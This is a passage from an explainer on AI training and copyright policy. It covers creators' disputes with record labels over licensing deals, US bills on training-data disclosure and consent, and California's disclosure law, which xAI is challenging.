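In March, the Copyright Alliance wrote that individual creators and creative companies had "never been more united" on AI. They agree that AI companies should pay, but Complete Music Update noted in January that creators' groups around the world were already criticising the major labels for secrecy about their deals. That criticism has since grown into an open letter and a lawsuit. The dispute doesn't weaken the case for licensing, but it does show that paying copyright owners is different from paying creators. The declaration's call for "licensing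 deals and partnerships" would guarantee only that copyright owners are paid.

### Bills on disclosure and consent

Copyright owners can't charge for copying they can't detect, so most of the bills in Congress address disclosure first. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena an AI developer's records through a court clerk if they believe in good faith that the developer trained on their work. If the developer refused to comply, courts would presume it had copied the work. House members introduced a matching bill in January 2026.

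The CLEAR Act, proposed by Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis in February 2026, would require developers to tell the Copyright Office, before releasing a model, which copyrighted works they had trained it on. That would help an illustrator who doesn't know which developers may have used their work. But the rule would be hard to follow for material scraped from the web, because almost everything people write or draw is copyrighted automatically and much of it doesn't name its creator.

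A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without express prior consent. Senator Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would declare that unlicensed training isn't fair use. Either proposal would give the campaign most of the legal changes it wants, but neither would set up a collecting society or decide how record labels should share licensing fees with musicians.

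Congress has passed none of these bills. Any still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The White House is unlikely to support the consent bills, because it wants the courts to decide when training needs a licence.

California has gone further on disclosure. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law in a federal appeals court. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems (summarised in *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). But the law requires a general summary of the data rather than a list of works, so a novelist who reads one may learn that a company trained on books but not whether it used hers.
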